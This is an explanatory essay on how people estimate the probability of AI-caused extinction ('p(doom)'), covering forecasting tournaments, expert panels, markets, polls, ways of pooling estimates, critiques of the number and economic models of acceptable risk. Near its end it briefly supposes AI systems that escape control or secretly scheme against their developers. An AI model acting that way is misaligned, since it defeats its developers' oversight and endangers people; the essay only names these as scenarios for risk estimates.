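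That alone is not a reason to ignore the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Members of both groups typically failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whom to believe about 2100.

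A survey after the tournament shows how much the forecasts of slow AI progress affected the estimates of extinction risk. Among the superforecasters who took it, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster who now accepts that AGI is coming should probably have a p(doom) several times higher than in 2022, but most of the gap with the experts would remain, because the two groups disagree mainly about what happens once AGI exists.

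Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. In a 2023 follow-up project, sceptical and concerned forecasters were about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they were much closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics put that probability at 30% and the concerned forecasters at 40%.

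### Newer forecasts and smaller disasters

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is, by 2100, to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the tournament, AI experts had given 12% for the same kind of catastrophe without assuming rapid progress. This suggests that the tournament's experts were a worried group, but it doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel consists of different people.

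Without either assumption, the panel's experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares those numbers with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction within a few decades. Amodei's figure was for a broader outcome with no deadline, so the forecasts are partly about different events.

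The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters' low extinction figures therefore reflect doubt that a disaster would grow large enough to cause extinction, rather than a belief that AI is harmless. Some panellists expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before a disaster could grow that large.

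Even for smaller disasters, estimates depend heavily on how researchers divide up the question. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated 24 AI risks separately. They gave 18 of them a better than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nothing special is done to reduce the risks. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The institute's panel put the chance of its own, milder event at no more than 25% by 2031. The 18 risks overlap, and some, such as inequality, are slow harms that the panel wouldn't have counted. Still, people who rate a long list one item at a time can easily end up with an implausible total.

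On 11 September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models do the forecasting. Each week, every model searches the web and submits probabilities with reasons. The questions cover losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that AIRO puts the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. He sees an advantage in asking about the smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn from them about the larger risks.

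Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about politics and economics, but how far that skill carries over to unusual questions is still unknown. The models can also look up the answers given by the institute's human panels, so if AIRO's forecasts match the experts', that may be because they draw on those answers.

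### Markets and Metaculus

Betting markets don't work for extinction, although having money at stake gives people a reason to think before they answer. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2100. If that happens, nobody will be left to pay or collect the dollar. Even someone with a p(doom) of 90% therefore has no reason to pay more than a token amount for the contract, unless they hope to resell it before then.

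The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives to the end of 2100, would leave someone alive to collect, but only after a very long wait. At 4% interest, a buyer who is certain of survival would pay 5.5 cents today for $1 due in 74 years, and one with a p(doom) of 10% would pay 4.9 cents. If interest rates fell to 3%, the buyer who is certain would pay about 11 cents. The price would therefore mostly reflect traders' views on interest rates. A market could fix this by paying interest on the stakes, but nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity dies out.

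One way to bet on catastrophe is a loan that the pessimist repays only if the world survives. An optimist who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would want at least $148 back in ten years for $100 lent now. A pessimist who thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will be around to collect can promise up to $185, because 80% of $185 is $148. A pessimist who agrees to repay $160 is acting as if the risk is at least 7.5%. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist not to spend the money and default, and a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 4% has no reason to offer more.

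Metaculus, a forecasting website, scores its users' predictions instead of taking bets, so users don't forgo interest on a stake while they wait for a result. But if anyone survives to check the scores, a user who gave extinction a 0.1% chance will beat one who gave it 10%, so a user who cares only about the score should answer close to zero. Metaculus therefore has to rely on users to answer honestly even when a lower number would score better. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in its updated version, reports that as of March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. Hadshar had earlier listed 1.9% for AI extinction by 2100 when comparing Metaculus with the 2022 tournament.

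Traders can at least bet on a question that will be settled while they are alive. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, cites a market that gave a 44% chance to an AI disaster causing $1 trillion of damage before 2070. Carlsmith put the chance of damage on that scale by 2070 at 14%, though he counted only damage by power-seeking systems. Anyone who uses such a proxy to estimate p(doom) must still judge how often a trillion-dollar disaster would lead to extinction, and no market can settle that. Such a disaster might even lower the risk of extinction by frightening governments into action.

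### Polls of the public

Pollsters often ask how worried people are rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who sees a 2% chance that everyone dies has good reason to be very worried, so if 70% of a country says it is worried about extinction, its median p(doom) could be 2% or 50%. The survey by Grace and colleagues has the same ambiguity. In it, 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. As Grace and colleagues point out, those respondents could have meant that the outcome would be disastrous, that it is likely, or both.

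Some polls do ask for a probability. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 35% chance to the smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. That was about half the chance superforecasters gave.

The public's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depend so much on how the question is asked that they are close to useless. In a study that accompanied the 2022 tournament, researchers showed some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. People accustomed to percentages may treat 1% as the smallest possible answer.

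The same could be true of the AI researchers' 5%. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but nobody seems to have asked AI researchers the "1 in X" version of the question, which would be an easy way to find out.

### Pooling estimates

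There are several ways to combine a group's answers into a single number, and the choice can greatly change the result. If five people give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 23% and the median is 5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives 6%. To calculate it, they convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. They then multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which is about 0.065. Dividing that by 1.065 converts it back into a probability.

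| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| The same without the 90% | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
| The same five, with 0.0001% in place of 0.1% | 23% | 5% | 1.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. Removing the highest of the five cuts it from 23% to 6.5%. The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the five estimates is correct but has no idea which.

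The geometric mean of odds has an advantage over the mean. If all five people double their odds after seeing the same new evidence, the pooled odds double too. But the method is very sensitive to tiny numbers. Changing one answer from 0.1% to 0.0001%, as in the last row, reduces the result from 6% to 1.6%, although hardly anyone could say what evidence would justify one answer over the other. A single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. Some AI Impacts respondents answered 0% and others 100%, so using the method on that survey requires altering their answers first.

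The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, so it is the safest summary of what a typical member of the group thinks. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it, and on the tournament's resolved questions the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. That improvement depends on people making different mistakes that partly cancel out. If everyone in a group has read the same arguments and attended the same meeting, they will err in the same direction, and no method of pooling their forecasts will remove the error.

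## Relying on other people's numbers, and whether stating them helps

People without time to work out a p(doom) can borrow one from an expert or a survey, and those who have one often move it towards what others think. Effective altruists therefore distinguish two kinds of estimate. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to other people's opinions.

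In 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that it would be 10–20% if he allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives only the 10–20% figure, which readers may mistake for Hinton's own reading of the evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A critic of p(doom) on LessWrong uses guesses about the number of beans in a jar to explain why it matters whether guesses are independent. The average of many separate guesses is often close to the true number. Suppose the first person writes down 1,000, and an expert who was about to write 5,000 sees this and writes 3,000 instead. The expert's answer may well be more accurate as a result, but the average of the two written numbers is 2,000, while the average of the two independent guesses would have been 3,000. The first person's guess now has three-quarters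 of the weight in the average instead of half.

The same thing happens when someone averages published p(doom) figures. Suppose nine researchers have independent impressions of 5% and Hinton has one of 50%. The mean is 9.5%. If Hinton defers to the others first and says 10%, the mean falls to 5.5% and loses most of the information that only he had. Deference can also push an average up, for example when people who would have said 1% raise their answers because a Nobel laureate said 10–20%.

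The usual advice is to state an independent impression in discussion and act on an all-things-considered view. The LessWrong critic takes this too far. The critic failed to tell any concrete story in which the development of superintelligence goes well, and so offers 100% as the number to include in an average, despite not believing that doom is certain. But doubt about one's own reasoning doesn't come from anyone else's opinion, so it is part of an independent impression. A reader of the post added that history belongs there too, such as what happened to the Neanderthals when they met modern humans, or how well early governments kept their armies from staging coups.

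### When to defer, and to whom

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* says it is reasonable for people who won't study the arguments to adopt the rough consensus of people they trust, but silly to defer to mainstream AI experts, because so many of them have paid little attention to the arguments. Field's survey, in which most experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, gives this some support. Mainstream opinion is still useful for predicting what governments and companies will do.

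But the selection effect Tyler described applies to the people who have studied the arguments longest. One effective altruist, uneasy about estimates such as 80% by 2070, suspects that selection also affects which arguments people discover and pass on. Superforecasters have a measured record, but on other questions. None of these groups is a neutral authority, so anyone who defers has to choose whom to trust and how much.

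That choice can matter more than the person's own reasoning. The writer who got 17.42% by giving superforecasters 60% of the weight would have reported 34% if he had given them 20%, and 5% if he had given them 90%. A reader can use such a figure only if the writer also gives the independent impression and the weights, as he did.

### No past cases, no theory, no track record

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They found none of the three things that could make such an estimate reliable: a reference class (a set of similar past events), a theory from which to calculate the odds, or a record of accurate forecasts of this kind.

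An extinction-level asteroid impact has no precedent in human history either, but scientists can estimate its probability from physics and astronomy. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post, calls such a probability "canonical", meaning it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks. The post, by someone who generally favours putting numbers on uncertainty, argues that estimates for unprecedented catastrophes lack this stability.

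Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the fullest case against relying on p(doom) estimates. Even the best forecasters have proved their accuracy only on short-term questions with a history of similar events. Calling p(doom) just a personal credence doesn't help either. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability. For example, someone who thinks of AI extinction as a new technology going wrong will start from different odds than someone who thinks of it as the arrival of a more intelligent species.

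These are good reasons to distrust any particular number, but they don't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One critic asked why they didn't also require policies to help if the risk is high. A policy chosen because it helps even if the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is high.

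The essay proposes acting without a number, as governments do when they prepare for pandemics. They can fund a range of approaches, prefer cheap and reversible measures, and set thresholds for observable harm. But several pandemics have occurred in the past century, so officials have a rough idea of the odds even if they never state it.

Officials need at least a rough estimate of the risk for AI too. Suppose a safety rule would cost $80 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 1%, the rule saves eight million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. If the risk is 0.0001%, it saves 800 lives, at $100 million each. At the $10 million that American economists commonly use as the value of a life, the rule is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.001%. Officials could therefore justify the rule without settling whether the risk is 1% or 50%, but they would have to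 believe it is above 0.001%.

### Hidden assumptions and badges of identity

Yudkowsky has five objections to exchanging p(doom) figures. A useful figure would depend on what people do about the risk. People who give the same figure may have very different ideas of how events will unfold. Turning a vague intuition into a number may distort it. Most people have never practised calibration, which means matching stated probabilities to how often events happen. He also thinks people use p(doom) socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

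The most pointed reply was to his third objection, that numbers make thinking harder. A reader asked for a proper defence of this claim, since numbers also make thinking clearer and let people check one belief against another. Dividing Buterin's two figures was one such check, and nobody could have done it if Buterin had only said he was worried.

The last objection has more anecdotal support. Another reader complained that people with a high p(doom) often say it's right to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa. King likewise calls the term a polarising in-group signal in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. Axios reported that when Hubinger gave his estimate, many people treated it as a public relations blunder or as marketing before Anthropic's stock market launch, both of which are theories about his employer. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, declines to give a number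 because he isn't confident in his answer and thinks the habit of asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

Hinton does give a probability, 10–20%, but TechSpot quotes him calling it "just a wild guess". In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the number wasn't based on science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction and only wanted to convey that the danger was real and serious. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

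Hinton can't entirely disown the number, though. In a BBC interview that month, he said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but he called 10% not unreasonable and, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports, thought it would be silly to say 1%. He evidently has a rough idea of how large the risk is, and Huang could fairly ask him to defend it.

### Fatalism

The LessWrong critic's other main complaint is that stating a probability leads people to treat an outcome as something they observe rather than influence. A man who tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years makes divorce more likely by saying so. She may answer with 14%, and he may then raise his own figure. Similarly, a company head who publicly predicts that competitors will never slow down is also telling them not to expect cooperation.

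A low figure can mislead in the same way. Some people have a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to see the danger and stop in time. Anyone who hears only the number may conclude there is no need to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the opposite case in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on their book's website. If most people with a high p(doom) think the world could prevent a catastrophe but won't, and everyone assumes they mean it can't, their pessimism may help cause a preventable disaster.

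Several readers of the LessWrong post answered that a person can expect to lose and still try to win. If a school football team has to play professionals, its captain should look for clever tactics and still expect defeat. A p(doom) can also take into account what the speaker expects people to do, and one reader estimated that almost any individual's choices change the total by less than 0.01 percentage points.

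That answer works for a private person but is much less convincing for the head of an AI company or a government, whose pessimism can change what rivals do. Such leaders should say both what they expect to happen and what the risk would be if others cooperated.

### Whether the number starts a useful conversation

Harford says people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention and to build a reputation, as well as to make decisions, and that even an accurate forecast can be useless for a decision. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered what form that computing would take in the 1980s and 1990s, when much of it moved to laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% whether to prepare for an engineered virus or for AI systems that escape control.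 Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to begin talking about either.

Shapira, who asks his guests on *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), thinks the answer shows where to start a discussion, though it may contain only about one bit of information, the amount in a yes or no. More than a third of his guests give a number outside the range of 10% to 90% or object to the question itself. If everyone's number fell within that range, he says, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. His best example of a useful answer comes from a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Their disagreement over policy became much clearer to him when Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%.

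A gap that wide probably explains much of their disagreement, but smaller gaps explain less. For example, Amodei's 25% is higher than the figures of many people who want AI development to stop, yet he runs one of the companies developing it.

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, whose writer has a p(doom) of about 80%, describes a similar use. If an employee of an AI company answers 80%, the writer moves on to what people in that position should do, which is sensible. If the answer is below 1%, the writer concludes that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments and explains them. That inference is unreliable, because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed the arguments for months and still gave very low figures. It is better to ask for the reasons behind a very low answer, as the writer also recommends.

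Mowshowitz defended the term to the LessWrong critic, arguing that "p(doom)" is catchy enough to make people think about existential risk, which they would otherwise ignore. The critic agreed that this had some value, but said other ideas could draw attention to the risk with less confusion, such as the detailed scenario *AI 2027* or METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

Refusing to give numbers has a drawback too. Many AI safety researchers are cheerful in conversation and, if asked about the risk, will call it "high", a word a climate scientist might use about climate change. Without a number, listeners can't tell that some of the AI researchers mean they will probably be killed. Critics reply that everyone knows words like "high" are vague, while a percentage looks precise even when two people mean different events by it. Giving a range for a defined event, such as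 "5–20% for extinction by 2100", mostly avoids both problems.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Economists have made formal use of p(doom) by calculating the highest risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts with an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, while the gain is 10%, so at first the AI is worth running.

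As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer with a total extinction risk of about one in three. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

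If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. But nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, and at the lower risk aversion, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1% and no chance if it is 2%.

Jones also calculates the highest acceptable risk when all the danger comes at once. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, does the same for AI that raises growth to 30%.

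| Risk aversion | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for Jones) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not given | Not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | Not given |

Growiec and Prettner's text misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%. Halving the death rate makes a large difference because longer lives offset the risk of death directly, while extra consumption soon adds little. At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise Jones's 4.9% to only 7.1%.

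In the row for a risk aversion of 2, the two papers' thresholds for faster growth alone differ by a factor of more than 4,000, mainly because the papers use different values for life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. At that risk aversion, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. Putting Jones's value into their formula raises the threshold from 0.001% to about 8%. Their conclusion that society should spend much more on AI safety may still be right, but the tiny thresholds are weak support for it.

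Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the lives of people now alive and arrives at a far higher acceptable risk. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. Building it then lengthens the average life as long as the chance of survival is more than 40/1,400, or about 3%, so he finds a risk of up to 97% acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

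The 97% figure comes from comparing building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, a delay is often better, though usually one of less than ten years. A LessWrong reader pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that, which suggests they care about something that average life expectancy leaves out.

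Two people with a p(doom) of 5% could therefore disagree completely about whether to build superintelligence. One might accept Bostrom's assumptions and the other Growiec and Prettner's, and no further evidence about AI would resolve their disagreement.

### Questions to ask instead

Yudkowsky would rather ask people to name the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they believe would prevent extinction. Their answers show what they think the danger is. A person who wants a permanent worldwide halt sees AI differently from one who wants companies to test their models more thoroughly.

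Readers found the question hard to answer because it doesn't specify whose policy, or whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One reader compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France for 50 years. A more useful question would have been which policies would best support peace, and how. Another reader proposed asking which policy would make AI risk no longer one of civilisation's top priorities, which at least gives a standard for success.

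The LessWrong critic prefers to ask what has changed someone's mind. A gloomy man might start with odds of 99:1 that humanity will die out, then learn of a promising safety technique and lower them to 9:1. His p(doom) is still 90%, and a listener with a p(doom) of 20% might raise it after hearing that number. Yet the man's evidence was reassuring, since it cut his odds by a factor of 11. If the listener finds it equally convincing, their odds should fall from 1:4 to 1:44, and their p(doom) from 20% to about 2%. People can rarely put a reliable number on the strength of their evidence, but they can describe the evidence, and the listener can then check whether it is new to them.

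A third approach is to give a separate probability for each policy. One safety researcher, who considers it crazy to discuss AI takeover without estimating its probability, mostly uses conditional figures like these, such as the risk if AI systems secretly scheme against their developers, or the risk if the leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead. Such figures can reveal disagreements that a single p(doom) hides. Suppose two officials both say 10%. The first thinks the risk is 5% if governments agree on strict limits and 30% if they don't, and puts the chance of an agreement at 80%. The second thinks the risk is 10% either way. The first therefore has a reason to work for an agreement that the second lacks.
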